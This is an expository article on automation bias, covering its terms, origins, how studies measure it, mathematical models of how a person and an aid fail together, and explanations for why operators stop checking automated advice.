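# Automation bias: how unchecked acceptance of automated advice creates new errors

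## What automation bias is

Automation bias is the tendency to let a decision-support system's output replace one's own checking. People act on the system's wrong advice or miss a problem because the system raised no alert, and they would not have made some of these errors working alone. Researchers first studied the bias in aviation and have since looked for it in hospitals and control rooms.

In breast screening, for example, software marks suspicious areas on a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, to help the reader examine it. Automation bias can lead the reader not to recall a patient for further tests when the software fails to mark a cancer that is visible on the film. In *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) showed two groups of British film readers cancers that the software had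 not marked. Readers with the software made the right decision 21% of the time, compared with 46% for those without it.

### The terms

The literature uses several overlapping words for what goes wrong here. This is how they divide up.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Decision-support system (aid) | A system that alerts, predicts, diagnoses or recommends while a person keeps the authority to decide | Prescribing software warns a ward doctor that two drugs interact |
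| Automation bias | Using an aid's output in place of one's own search for and weighing of information | A doctor reads the printed interpretation of a heart trace and skips the trace |
| Commission error | Acting on wrong advice from an aid although other available information contradicts it | A pilot shuts down the engine an automated checklist names, while the gauges show the fire in the other one |
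| Omission error | Failing to act on a problem because the aid did not flag it | A control-room operator lets a tank overfill because no alarm sounds, though the level gauge is climbing |
| Complacency | Monitoring an automated system less than its chance of failure warrants | A crew stops comparing the autopilot's track with the flight plan |
| Compliance | Acting when the aid warns | A pilot climbs when the collision warning sounds |
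| Reliance | Not acting when the aid stays silent | The same pilot holds altitude because no warning has sounded |
| Verification | Checking an aid's output against information that does not come from the aid | A nurse counts the pulse by hand after a monitor alarm |
| Under-reliance | Rejecting or ignoring an aid's correct advice | A nurse silences a genuine alarm without looking at the patient |

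Compliance and reliance are not errors in themselves. A pilot who climbs in response to a true collision warning is complying correctly. Recent work on AI advice also uses "reliance" more loosely, to mean taking any advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice.

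*Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious-disease medicine, gives a clinical example of commission errors. It cites a study in which clinicians accepted a machine's wrong diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, in a quarter of cases. Omission and commission errors can also occur in the same task. *The message matters* (Patterson and Kunar, 2024) describes how both misses and false alarms rise when detection software for mammograms fails.

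A commission error requires other information that contradicts the aid, so the definition is easier to apply in a cockpit than in a clinic. A pilot can check the aid against gauges, but a mammogram reader has only the film, which may be ambiguous. When she follows wrong advice, it is often unclear whether she overrode good evidence or used the only extra cue she had to settle a real doubt.

Complacency concerns how little someone monitors an automated system, while automation bias concerns what she does with its output. In *Trust in Automation*, Lee and See (2004) describe how the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to intervene when the automated navigation system malfunctioned and the ship drifted off course until it ran aground. The two ideas developed separately, and *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) later combined them in one account based on attention.

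Neville Moray objected to the word "complacency" because it blames operators for what is often a fault in the tool. *Computer Aided Detection*, a handbook chapter on mammography by Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, supports his objection at least in part. The software they studied averaged about two marks per case in one earlier evaluation, though it left some films unmarked, and a large proportion of its marks were false. When marks are that common, the absence of a mark can carry more information than its presence. A reader who relaxes over an unmarked film has therefore learned something true about her tool, but she is still badly placed to catch a cancer that it misses.

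### Where the idea came from

People worried about this problem before it was called automation bias. In *Ironies of Automation*, a paper on process plants, Bainbridge (1983) argued that designers automate because they think operators are unreliable, but then leave those same operators the tasks they could not work out how to automate. The operators are left mostly to monitor the plant and take over when something breaks.

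Operators struggle to take over from automation because manual skill fades without practice. A formerly experienced operator may make the process swing around its target value. Operators also lack a picture of what the plant has been doing. Manual operators sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes early to build one, but an operator who must step in during an emergency doesn't have that time.

Watching also fails because, as vigilance experiments had found, even highly motivated people can keep effective visual attention on a source where very little happens for only about half an hour. Engineers therefore add alarms, but Bainbridge asked "who notices when the alarm system is not working properly". The operator will not notice if the system has worked well for a long time. Making operators keep a log does not help much, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. When a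 computer is used because it decides faster and on more factors than a person can, nobody can check its decisions in real time, and the operator can only judge whether they look acceptable.

Bainbridge also saw the opposite failure. At one automated plant she knew of, managers had to be present on the night shift, or the operators switched the process to manual. She also reported a study by Ephrath in which computer aiding made performance worse, because the operators made the decisions anyway and checking the computer added to their workload. Any remedy that consists of telling people to check more also adds to their work. *The ironies of 'human factors'* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) applies her sense of irony, in which a solution enlarges the problem it was meant to solve, to the training, procedures and design that human-factors engineers themselves depend on.

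Her main subject was machines that act while people watch. One partial answer was to build machines that only advise and leave the decisions to the expert. In 1996 the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka described how advice could cause the same problem. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), a study of national-security decisions, quotes their description of how the aid's output becomes a "heuristic replacement of vigilant information seeking and processing". A heuristic is a mental shortcut. The handbook chapter by Alberdi and colleagues credits the phrase "automation bias" to a 1998 study in which Mosier and others watched pilots in simulated flight and sorted their mistakes into omissions and commissions.

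In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley set out a wider scheme. They defined *use* as voluntarily switching automation on or off. *Misuse* is overreliance, which leads people to monitor poorly and make biased decisions. Automation bias is a form of misuse. *Disuse* is neglect or underuse, commonly caused by false alarms, which arise because designers often ignore how rare the thing they want to detect is. Suppose a fault is present in 10 of 10,000 checks, and an alarm catches all 10 but also sounds on 1% of the healthy checks. It will sound about 110 times, and roughly one alarm in eleven will be real. An operator who learns from this record to ignore the alarm will eventually ignore a real fault.

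In the same scheme, *abuse* is when designers and managers automate a function without due regard for its effects on people, so that the operator's job becomes a by-product of the automation. Bainbridge similarly complained that automation leaves people an arbitrary collection of tasks. Parasuraman and Riley add that abuse can promote both misuse and disuse, so an operator's error can stem partly from decisions that designers and managers made earlier.

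The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), prepared with help from over 100 experts, discusses automation bias among the risks to human autonomy and concludes that it persists with new AI tools. The report covers both parts of the older definition, overlooking problems and following wrong advice, and notes that the effect varies by task. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a paper on computer-assisted pathology, cites one experiment in which time pressure increased dependence on automation and another in which it reduced it.

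### Three ways of measuring it

Mosier and Skitka describe a process in which people use an aid's output instead of looking for themselves. Researchers can rarely observe this directly, so most studies count errors. Error counts miss the doctor who accepts a correct machine reading without ever looking at the heart trace, because that doctor has shown the bias in full but made no mistake. Studies also count errors in three different ways, which do not measure quite the same thing.

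Alberdi and colleagues' handbook chapter defines automation bias as present when people make more errors with an aid than without one on the same task. In the mammography experiment at the start of this section, for example, 20 readers judged 60 cases with the software, and 19 others judged the same cases without it. The researchers had chosen the cases so that the software failed on 20 of the 30 cancers. Six of the cancers were probably invisible on film. The gap is still large when those six are excluded, with readers correctly judging 33% of the unmarked cancers with the software and 54% without it.

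It is less certain how much of that gap the software caused. The researchers designed the unaided half only after seeing the results of the aided half, so they could not assign readers to groups at random. The aided readers also did somewhat worse on cancers that the software had marked correctly (81% against 90%, a difference within the range of chance), and they recalled fewer healthy women. Readers who recall fewer women overall will miss more cancers even without bad advice. The gap was widest where the software had marked nothing, which suggests that the software contributed, but part of the gap may come from a difference in how ready each group was to recall women.

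Using the same people in both conditions removes that problem but creates others. In the larger trial from which this experiment grew, 50 readers saw 180 cases both with and without the software, and on average it made no significant difference. Yet about 28% of the readers' recall decisions differed between the two conditions. The software may have caused some of those changes, helping on some cases and hurting on others, and some surely occurred because experts are not always consistent when they see a hard case twice. Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, had six radiologists read the same 90 chest films four times, first with no AI result and then with sham results that were wrong on 12 films. The unaided reading always came first, so practice and memory could have affected the comparison.

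Even a perfect comparison of this kind does not show how the error happened. It counts one miss whether the reader never searched the unmarked film or saw the tumour and convinced herself it wasn't one.

A **negative consultation** occurs when a person changes a correct judgment to a wrong one after seeing an automated aid's advice. Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011) proposed counting these cases in *Automation bias*, a systematic review centred on healthcare. *Stuck on Suggestions* adopts the proposal because it separates automation bias from other reasoning errors. Researchers record a person's answer, show the advice, and record the answer again. *Artificial intelligence-supported lung cancer detection by multi-institutional readers with multi-vendor chest radiographs* documents one such case, in which a physician found a cancer on a chest film but withdrew the finding after the software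 failed to detect it.

Rates of automation bias can look small when they are calculated across all cases, including those where it could not occur. *Automated Contouring and Planning in Radiation Therapy* cites a study of a computerised diagnostic system in which clinicians gave up their own correct decision for erroneous advice in 6% of cases. Such a reversal, called a negative consultation, can happen only when the aid is wrong and the person was initially right. If an aid were wrong in 20 of 100 cases and the clinician were initially right in 15 of those 20, six reversals would be 6% of all cases but 40% of the cases where one was possible.

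Some studies report only the net change in accuracy, which hides how often people changed correct answers to wrong ones. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a radiography study, accuracy rose by 13.4 points after correct AI feedback and fell by 4.8 points after incorrect feedback (9.6 among students). The 4.8-point fall may understate these reversals, because any errors that people corrected after seeing incorrect feedback would offset some of them.

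The larger gap in the count comes from making people commit to an answer before they see the advice. By then they have already done the search that automation bias is supposed to replace. The count therefore includes only people who abandon their own judgment. It misses people who never form one, which is how many omission errors in a cockpit or control room would arise. This matters for the recent literature because in 20 of the 22 experiments reviewed by Raees and Papangelis, participants answer once before seeing advice. Only four experiments show advice from the start, and some of those use both procedures.

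One way to measure automation bias is to give everyone advice and compare their decisions when it is right with their decisions when it is wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes the best-known example, by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists gave the right rating 82.3% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 45.5% of the time when it was wrong.

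The 37-point difference combines any gain from good advice with any loss from bad advice, so without an unaided baseline, nobody can tell how much harm the aid did. The difference also does not separate too much trust in a machine from the effect of ordinary misinformation. People tend to do worse when any credible source gives them a false statement, and a wrong note from a senior colleague might have lowered these readers' scores as much. Giving another group the same wrong advice under a colleague's name would help to tell the two apart.

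The measure can be very misleading. Suppose a reader alone answers a yes-or-no question correctly 80% of the time and an aid does so 95% of the time, with independent errors. They disagree in 23% of cases, with the aid right in 19% of all cases and the reader in 4%. If she knows nothing else about the case, her best policy is to follow the aid every time. She then scores 100% under right advice and 0% under wrong advice, the widest gap possible, while her overall accuracy rises from 80% to 95%. The 4% of cases in which she gives up a right answer would also count as negative consultations. Real readers usually also know how clear the film is, and automation bias in the strict sense is the failure to use that knowledge.

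No single kind of study answers every question about automation bias. Researchers use mathematical models to calculate how often a person and an aid should fail together, given the cases on which each fails alone. Experiments in simulators and reading rooms, where researchers plant the aid's mistakes, are the best way to establish cause. Trials with language models test whether the effect extends to advice written as fluent argument. Only evidence from systems in daily use can show how often the bias occurs at work and whether it harms anyone, but there is seldom an unaided reading of the same case for comparison. Accident reports can show how one unchecked output led to a loss, but they omit the occasions when a crew caught the same fault in time. Tests of countermeasures measure which changes to the aid, the training or the procedure reduce errors, and how much good advice people ignore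 as a result.

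## Models of how a person and a machine fail together

People often claim that a person and an automated aid together produce failures that neither would produce alone. Testing this claim on a single event requires knowing what the pair did, what the person would have done without the aid, and what the aid would have decided by itself if every alert counted as a yes and every silence as a no. When the pair gets the event wrong, there are four possibilities, because the person and the aid could each have been right or wrong alone.

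| Aid deciding alone | Person deciding alone | The pair's error |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | A shared failure |
| Right | Wrong | A missed rescue: the aid had the answer and the person did not use it |
| Wrong | Right | An **inherited error** |
| Right | Right | An **interaction error** |

Most of the standard examples of automation bias are inherited errors. When a film reader misses a cancer that the software didn't mark, but that she would have caught alone, the aid has done harm. The error isn't new, though, because the software had already made it. Only interaction errors strictly fit the claim that unchecked acceptance of automated advice creates new errors.

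Automation bias can hardly cause an interaction error in a yes-or-no decision. The aid is right in such a case, so a person who follows it is right too. She can go wrong only by rejecting or overlooking correct advice about an event she would have judged correctly without it, which is under-reliance or distraction.

An experiment with student pilots suggests that this does happen. In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005) had 39 student pilots fly a simulated drone while searching the ground for targets and watching gauges for system faults. There were ten faults, each lasting 30 seconds. One group had no alarm for the faults. Another had an alarm that missed one fault and gave three false alerts. During the busy parts of the flight, pilots without an alarm caught 92% of the faults, while pilots with this alarm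 caught 42%. The one fault that the alarm missed could explain this difference only if very few of the ten faults fell in the busy periods. The alarm probably sounded for most of the faults that its users missed, and a pilot without an alarm would probably have noticed those faults.

The eye-tracking data suggest that pilots distrusted the alarm that gave false alerts. They took 16 seconds to look at the gauges after it sounded, compared with about 4.5 seconds for pilots with a perfect alarm. Wickens and colleagues estimate that they then spent another 7.5 seconds checking that the fault was real. Each group had only about ten pilots, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The handbook chapter by Alberdi and colleagues likewise reports many cases where film readers did worse with the software than without it on cancers it had marked correctly, though chance must explain some of them.

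The classification favors an aid that alerts often. Software that marks films as often as the mammography aid does would recall nearly every woman if it decided alone. It would therefore count as "right" on most cancers, and a reader who missed one of them could be classed as making an interaction error, even though nobody would trust the aid to work alone.

### What data can show about harm

Nobody can observe an interaction error directly, because a person can't meet the same event for the first time both with and without the aid. But average miss rates can show the minimum number of these errors. If pilots miss 30 in 100 of the faults that their alarm announces, and similar pilots with no alarm miss 10 in 100 of the same faults, then at least 20 of the 30 are interaction errors. If the pilots with the alarm miss fewer faults than those without it, the minimum is zero, but there may still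 be some interaction errors, because the alarm may help pilots catch more faults than it causes them to miss.

In *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024) faced the same difficulty when they tried to limit harm by design. They studied systems that give an expert a short list of possible answers and require her to choose from it. They counted a system as harmful in a case if the expert would have been right without the list but was wrong with it. This definition covers inherited and interaction errors together.

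One way to estimate harm before anyone uses the system is to assume that shortening a list never hurts as long as the right answer stays on it, so anyone who would pick the right answer from a longer list would also pick it from a shorter one. Working alone is treated as choosing from a list of every possible answer. Harm can then occur only when the list leaves out the right answer and the expert would have given it on her own, and anyone can count those cases from her unaided answers. The assumption is plausible, but it excludes interaction errors by assumption rather than evidence. No experiment can verify it, because it compares two answers by the same person to the same case with everything else held fixed.

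Straitouri and colleagues also offer a weaker assumption that experiments can test: on average, shorter lists that contain the right answer don't lower the success rate. This assumption gives only a range for the harm. Suppose an expert alone is right on 90 cases in 100, and the list leaves out the right answer on 5 of those 90 and on 1 of the 10 she gets wrong. The list certainly harms her on 5 cases. It might also harm her on up to 9 others, as long as it corrects at least as many of her mistakes, so the total is between 5 and 14. When they tried their method on human predictions from two studies, the settings that gave the best average accuracy were not the ones that did the least harm.

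### Why separate failure rates cannot be multiplied

*Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems* (Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi, 2003) treats a film reader and her software as a reliability engineer would treat two components that back each other up. In the simplest model, a cancer goes unnoticed only if both miss it. If each misses 10% of cancers and their misses are independent, together they miss 1%.

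That figure holds only if the two miss cancers independently, and some cancers are hard for everyone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fifth of cancers are hard, that reader and software each miss half of these, and that neither ever misses an easy one. Each still misses 10% overall. On the hard fifth, however, they both miss a quarter, which is 5% of all cancers and five times what multiplication predicted. The missing 4 points are the covariance of the two failure rates, a measure of how far they rise and fall together from case to case:

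chance that both miss = (average miss rate of the aid × average miss rate of the person) + covariance

Here the person and the machine fail together because the same films are hard for both, not because either has influenced the other. The covariance can also be negative, in which case the aid is strong where the person is weak and the pair fails less often than the product of their separate failure rates. Strigini and colleagues call this useful "diversity", and they note that software which caught the cancers readers find hardest could be very useful even if it were much worse on most others. People can also add diversity. In *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment in child protection, outcomes improved when workers could see an algorithm's risk scores, yet the workers did not direct investigations toward the children with higher scores. They used other information that complemented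 the scores.

Multiplication also goes wrong because a reader's own miss rate may change once she has an aid. The 2003 paper therefore sets out a second model, which makes no assumption about how the aid affects her. It sorts cases into classes of similar difficulty. For each class *x*:

- *p(x)* is the share of cases that belong to the class
- *m(x)* is the chance that the aid fails
- *hf(x)* is the chance that the person fails when the aid has failed
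- *hs(x)* is the chance that the person fails when the aid has succeeded

The chance that the pair fails is then

P(failure) = Σₓ p(x) · [ m(x) · hf(x) + (1 − m(x)) · hs(x) ]

The paper's notation for *m*, *hf* and *hs* is PMf, PHf|Mf and PHf|Ms. The paper applies the equation only to missed cancers, so every case in the sum is a patient who has cancer. The same equation would apply to false recalls, but with different values.

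Strigini and colleagues illustrate it with made-up figures of a realistic size.

| Class | Share of cancers in practice | m | hf | hs | Pair misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 7% | 18% | 14% | 14.3% |
| Difficult | 10% | 41% | 90% | 40% | 60.5% |

Weighting the two classes by their shares gives an overall miss rate of 18.9%. In a trial where a fifth of the cancers were difficult, the same readers using the same software would miss 23.5%. This matters because trials often use an unusual mix of films. Fewer than 1% of screened women have cancer, so a trial that copied everyday practice would take far too long.

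If the designers cut the software's failures tenfold for the easy cancers, which are nine times as common as the difficult ones, the overall miss rate falls only from 18.9% to 18.7%. The same improvement for the difficult cancers instead lowers it to 17.1%. The benefit depends on the gap between *hf* and *hs*, which is 4 points for easy cancers and 50 for difficult ones. No improvement to the software can bring the miss rate in a class below *hs* unless the readers change too.

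Using only the average *m*, *hs* and gap across the two classes would also be misleading here. The predicted miss rate would be about 17.5%, but the true rate is higher because the software fails most often on the cancers where its failure most affects the reader.

Strigini and colleagues warn against reading the gap between *hf* and *hs* as the influence of the aid. If a class contains some easier films that reader and software both get right and some harder ones that both get wrong, there will be a gap even if the reader never looks at the software's marks. Also, *hf* is not the rate at which she would fail without the aid. A reader who has come to ignore the marks completely can have no gap and still do worse than she would alone, if the marks distract her.

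The values may also be linked. A better aid lowers *m*, but readers who notice the improvement may pay less attention, which raises *hf*. Strigini and colleagues doubt that screening readers would notice, because cancers are rare and software misses are rarer still. Failures are more frequent in other jobs, so the concern is more serious there.

### A worked example

In an invented example, 100 events need action, and a person working alone misses 10% of them. An aid works on 94 of the events and fails on the other 6. With the aid, she misses 2% of the events on which it works and 40% of those on which it fails.

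| | Events | Expected misses without the aid | Expected misses with the aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aid works | 94 | 9.4 | 1.9 |
| Aid fails | 6 | 0.6 | 2.4 |
| All | 100 | 10 | 4.3 |

The aid more than halves her misses, and an organisation that cared only about the total would be right to install it. But on the six events where the aid fails, her expected misses quadruple from 0.6 without it to 2.4 with it, so at least 1.8 of those misses are inherited errors. The 1.9 misses on the other 94 events could include some interaction errors or none.

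The aid does net harm once it fails often enough. Her miss rate with it is 0.02 + 0.38*m*, which reaches her unaided 10% when *m* = 0.08/0.38, or about 21%. In general, if *u* is the unaided miss rate, the break-even point is (*u* − *hs*)/(*hf* − *hs*). This point is sensitive to *hf*, and would drop to about 12% if she missed 70% of the events on which the aid failed, or rise to about 44% if she missed only 20%. If *hs* is higher than *u*, as it seems to have been for the busy drone pilots, and *hf* is higher still, there is no break-even point and the aid increases misses however rarely it fails.

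The calculation holds *hf* and *hs* fixed while the aid gets worse. A real operator whose aid failed on a fifth of events would probably notice and rely on it less, so the true break-even point may be higher. Wickens and colleagues cite an estimate that automation of this kind stops being useful below about 70% reliability, but that estimate counts false alerts as well as misses, so it isn't directly comparable with the break-even point.

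The example also assumes that the six events are no harder than the rest. If they were hard enough that she would have missed half of them alone, she would miss 2.4 with the aid instead of 3, and the same 40% would be a sign that the aid's presence helped even where it failed. The 40% can't be interpreted without an unaided miss rate for those six events.

### How an aid moves the decision threshold

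Signal detection theory, a mathematical account of decisions under uncertainty, shows that even an ideally careful person can miss 40% of what her automated aid misses. Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, used the theory to analyse people who work with automatic alerting systems in factories, on flight decks and in control rooms.

The theory treats the evidence in front of a person as a single number, such as how suspicious a patch of film looks. Targets score higher on average than non-targets, but the two ranges overlap. The person's sensitivity, *d′*, is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. She picks a cutoff and acts on anything above it. Raising the cutoff produces more misses and fewer false alarms, and lowering it does the reverse.

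The best cutoff for deciding that a target is present depends on how likely a target is and how serious each kind of mistake is. Because a target is more likely after an alert and less likely without one, the operator should require less evidence of her own after an alert and more when there is none.

Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, work through a case in which person and aid each have a *d′* of 1, targets and non-targets are equally common, and a false alarm counts half as much as a miss. Non-targets score −0.5 on average and targets 0.5. Without the aid, the best cutoff is ln(0.5), or about −0.693. The aid alerts on 79% of targets and 42% of non-targets, so an alert lowers the cutoff by ln(0.79/0.42), or about 0.63. It stays silent on 21% of targets and 58% of non-targets, so silence raises the cutoff by ln(0.58/0.21),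 or about 1.01. These shifts would be the same for any user with a *d′* of 1, however the two errors are weighted. The error rates are the areas under the score distributions on the wrong side of each cutoff.

| | Best cutoff | Targets missed | Non-targets mistaken for targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| No aid | −0.693 | 12% | 58% |
| Aid alerts | −1.321 | 3% | 79% |
| Aid silent | 0.313 | 43% | 21% |
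| With the aid, overall | | 12% | 45% |

This observer examines every case fully and weighs all her evidence correctly, yet she misses 43% of the targets that the aid does not flag. Alone, she would have missed 12% of them. The other 31 percentage points are inherited errors, and she is right to risk them because her total misses barely change while her false alarms fall from 58% to 45%. Researchers who counted only her total misses would conclude that the aid had no effect, while those who counted her misses on targets the aid did not flag would conclude that she had a severe automation bias.

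She never makes an interaction error. An alert only lowers her cutoff, so if a target triggers an alert, she still catches it whenever she would have caught it alone. The absence of an alert only raises her cutoff, so she still dismisses any non-target she would have dismissed alone. Interaction errors occur only if something else goes wrong, such as a loss of attention or a cutoff that moves in the wrong direction.

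Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009), in *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, point out that a screening programme can recall only so many women. If the software's marks lead to more recalls, a film reader may apply a stricter cutoff to every feature to keep the number down. If she is stricter about unmarked features, she will miss some cancers that the software also missed. If she stays too strict about a marked feature, she makes an interaction error.

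The reader may also set a stricter standard for recall before she sees the software's marks. Without software, she might recall a woman because of a doubtful shadow. With it, she may provisionally leave the shadow alone because the marks will give her a second chance to consider it. If the software then doesn't mark the shadow, she leaves her decision unchanged. The instructions forbid changing a "recall" to a "no recall" because a mark is absent, but she never decided on a recall, so a check of her recorded decisions would find no violation. Alberdi and colleagues add that this can happen even if she doesn't trust the software much.

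A person can make the same error by shifting their decision threshold or by skipping the search, so an experimenter has to watch where people look to tell the two causes apart.

In the experiments that Meyer and Kuchar review, people usually moved their thresholds too little when the aid was good. They also kept responding to warnings that were unrelated to the state of the system. In one early study, people listened for a faint sound while a light signalled when it was likely. They generally gave the light too little weight. But when the light was highly reliable, they seemed to stop listening closely, even though the sound alone was still a better guide than the light.

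*Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection* also found strong under-use. Participants had an aid with a *d′* of 3 that gave its judgment and an estimate of its certainty. Their performance came close to that of the least efficient strategies the study modelled for combining their own judgment with the aid's, and they gained much less from the aid than pairs of people gain from each other. These results count against the idea that people defer to machines by default. However, they come from simple tasks in which the evidence was already on the screen and took little effort to examine, which is seldom true in a cockpit or a busy clinic.

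Even when a person weights an aid's advice perfectly, the pair does only modestly better than the better of the two would alone. By Meyer and Kuchar's calculation, a person and an aid who each have a *d′* of 1 reach at most about 1.3 together. Pairing the same person with an aid whose *d′* is 0.5 yields 1.08, and pairing her with one whose *d′* is 2 yields 2.06. If she trusts the weaker aid too much or the stronger one too little, the pair does worse than its better member would alone. These figures assume that the person and the aid err independently on a given kind of event. The gains are smaller when both draw on the same evidence, as a reader and her software do.

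### How risk moves from one group to another

In the worked example, the aid made 94 events safer and made six riskier. If nobody can tell beforehand which six, every event has the same 4.3% chance of being missed, down from 10% without the aid, and everyone has reason to want it. This no longer holds if the aid's failures are concentrated in a group that someone could have identified in advance.

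In another example with invented numbers, 1,000 patients have a disease, 900 in its common form and 100 in a rare form. Doctors alone miss 8% of the common cases. The aid fails on 3% of them, and doctors using it miss 2% of the cases where it works and 40% of those where it fails. Doctors alone miss 15% of the rare cases. The aid fails on 40% of them, perhaps because its developers had few examples to work from, and doctors using it miss 5% of the cases where it works and 50% of those where it fails.

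| | Patients | Missed without the aid | Missed with the aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common form | 900 | 72 | 28 |
| Rare form | 100 | 15 | 23 |
| All | 1,000 | 87 | 51 |

Overall, the aid prevents 36 missed diagnoses, but it raises the risk of a miss for a patient with the rare form from 15% to 23%. A trial that reported only the total would record a clear success. Alberdi and colleagues give the example of an aid that lowers the risk for the average patient but raises it for patients of a certain age or ethnic group. They also note that the total can mislead if misses in the smaller group do more damage. In the invented case, the aid avoids 44 misses of the common form and adds 8 of the rare one, so it would do net harm if missing the rare form were more than about five and a half times as bad as missing the common one.

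Whether such an aid is acceptable depends on more than its average performance. Someone who cares only about total harm will accept it as long as the misses are equally serious. Someone who thinks a new tool should not make identifiable patients worse off will want doctors to use it only for the common form, if they can tell the two forms apart before consulting it, or will want the developers to improve its performance on the rare form first. The equation can't resolve this disagreement, but evaluators need to measure its terms *m*, *hf* and *hs* for each group, along with the unaided miss rate, before people can debate whether the aid is acceptable.

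An aid may also improve most doctors and make a few worse, so that those few doctors' patients receive worse care. In the 50-reader mammography trial, later analyses by Alberdi and colleagues suggested that the software helped less sensitive readers detect easy cancers but made more sensitive readers worse at detecting difficult ones. The two effects cancelled out in that set of films, but with a different mix of readers or cancers, the average effect could have been positive or negative.

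## Explanations of why people stop checking

The equations for a pair's failures assume that a person may miss more when her aid has failed, but they don't explain why. Researchers have offered several explanations, many of which fit the same error equally well. The explanations differ mainly on when people would check less and what would make them check more again.

### Effort, attention and shared responsibility

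Mosier and Skitka suggest that people stop checking to save effort. Finding and weighing information takes work, while accepting an aid's answer takes almost none. A rule of thumb such as "the computer is usually right" also gives acceptable results most of the time. If this is the cause, people should check less whenever checking is laborious, even if they have nothing else to do. They should check more when they expect to have to justify their decisions, because they will need reasons to give.

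Parasuraman and Manzey put attention at the centre instead, in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*. Their model has five steps:

1. A person brings to the task some tendency to monitor automation loosely. Its strength depends on her attitudes to technology and her confidence in herself, and also on how reliable and consistent the system is and how much of the work it does.
2. Circumstances determine whether she acts on that tendency. Other tasks, a heavy workload or tiredness draw her attention away from the automated one.
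3. Her attention to the raw data then drops in one of two ways. She looks at less of it, or she looks at it without taking it in.
4. In both cases she loses track of what is really happening. If the aid is working, nothing goes wrong. If it has failed, she may overlook the problem or act on the wrong advice.
5. The outcome changes the tendency she started with. A long run without bad consequences strengthens it, which psychologists call learned carelessness, and a failure that she notices weakens it.

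Saving effort does not easily explain why people look at information without taking it in. A pilot who never opens the engine display saves some work, but one who reads a gauge that contradicts the aid and follows the aid anyway has done the work without benefiting from it. An experimenter who records only which displays people open would count the second pilot as having verified the advice. Complacency also occurred when experimenters superimposed the automated task on a display in front of participants, because the participants did not focus on it.

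The attention model predicts that people will check least when several tasks compete for their attention, and that giving them only one task will restore much of the checking. But the model can explain almost any error, because even if a participant looked at the right gauge, researchers can say she didn't take in the reading. A fair test needs separate evidence of what she took in, such as her answer when asked afterwards what the gauge read.

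Learning from experience may explain much of why people stop checking, without any appeal to character. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* (2000) describes a computer simulation of a network of simple units whose links change as it learns. The simulation reproduced the basic complacency effect, as well as the effects of varying the automation's reliability, making the task more complex and handing control back to the operator from time to time. People may not learn in the same way, but the result makes the feedback in Parasuraman and Manzey's last step more plausible.

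The social explanation is that people may treat the aid as a teammate and feel less responsible for finding problems themselves. People often work less hard in groups than they would alone, which psychologists call social loafing. If this explanation is right, people should feel less responsible as soon as the aid is switched on, even if its output saves them no work. A second person in the room should have a similar effect, and making one person solely answerable for the result should reduce it.

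### Trust against self-confidence

In the early 1990s John Lee and Neville Moray studied people who ran a simulated pasteurisation plant and could choose between automatic and manual control. People tended to use the automation when they trusted it more than they trusted their own control, and to take over when they did not, so trust in the automation alone was not enough to predict their choice.

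On this account, an expert may check an aid closely on one kind of case and barely at all on another, even though her opinion of the aid stays the same. Alberdi's group found that expert operators often have firm beliefs about which tasks they do well. A researcher could test the explanation by changing only an operator's self-confidence, for example through practice, and keeping the aid the same. If the operator then checked more, effort could not easily explain the change unless practice had also made checking quicker.

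However, Lee and Moray's operators were choosing whether to control a pump themselves or leave it to automation. Applying the result to advice requires assuming that people decide whether to check a recommendation the same way they decide whether to hand over a task.

### Paths that need no trust

In their 2009 paper, Alberdi and colleagues combined many of these explanations in a graph of causes. All the arrows lead to one outcome, in which a person misses more targets with an alerting aid than she would without it. Three changes in her behaviour can directly produce this outcome.

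- **Reduced search.** She does not finish looking for suspicious features, or does not examine all the data she needs.
- **Explicit diagnostic misuse.** She gives the aid's prompts more weight than its designers intended. A film reader does this if she breaks the rule against withdrawing a recall because a mark is absent. The misuse is "explicit" because someone, perhaps the reader herself, could identify the violation.
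- **Raised diagnostic threshold.** She requires stronger evidence than before to act on a feature that the aid has not marked, which is the shift of cutoff that signal detection theory describes.

Any one of them is enough to cause a miss, and several routes lead to them.

| Starting point | How it can lead to a miss | Must she trust the aid? |
|---|---|---|
| She trusts the aid more than herself | She leaves the decision to it | Yes |
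| The aid is simply available | She feels less responsible, as people do in groups | No |
| The case is very uncertain and she has no better source | She leans on the aid more than she normally would | No |
| The aid gives many false prompts | Working through them takes time and attention, so she does not finish her search | No |
| A true prompt sits among obviously false ones | She dismisses the whole cluster | No, she distrusts it |
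| Unprompted areas rarely contain a target | She searches them less | Only as far as its record warrants |
| The aid is sensitive and she can raise only so many alarms | She becomes stricter about unprompted features | Only as far as its record warrants |

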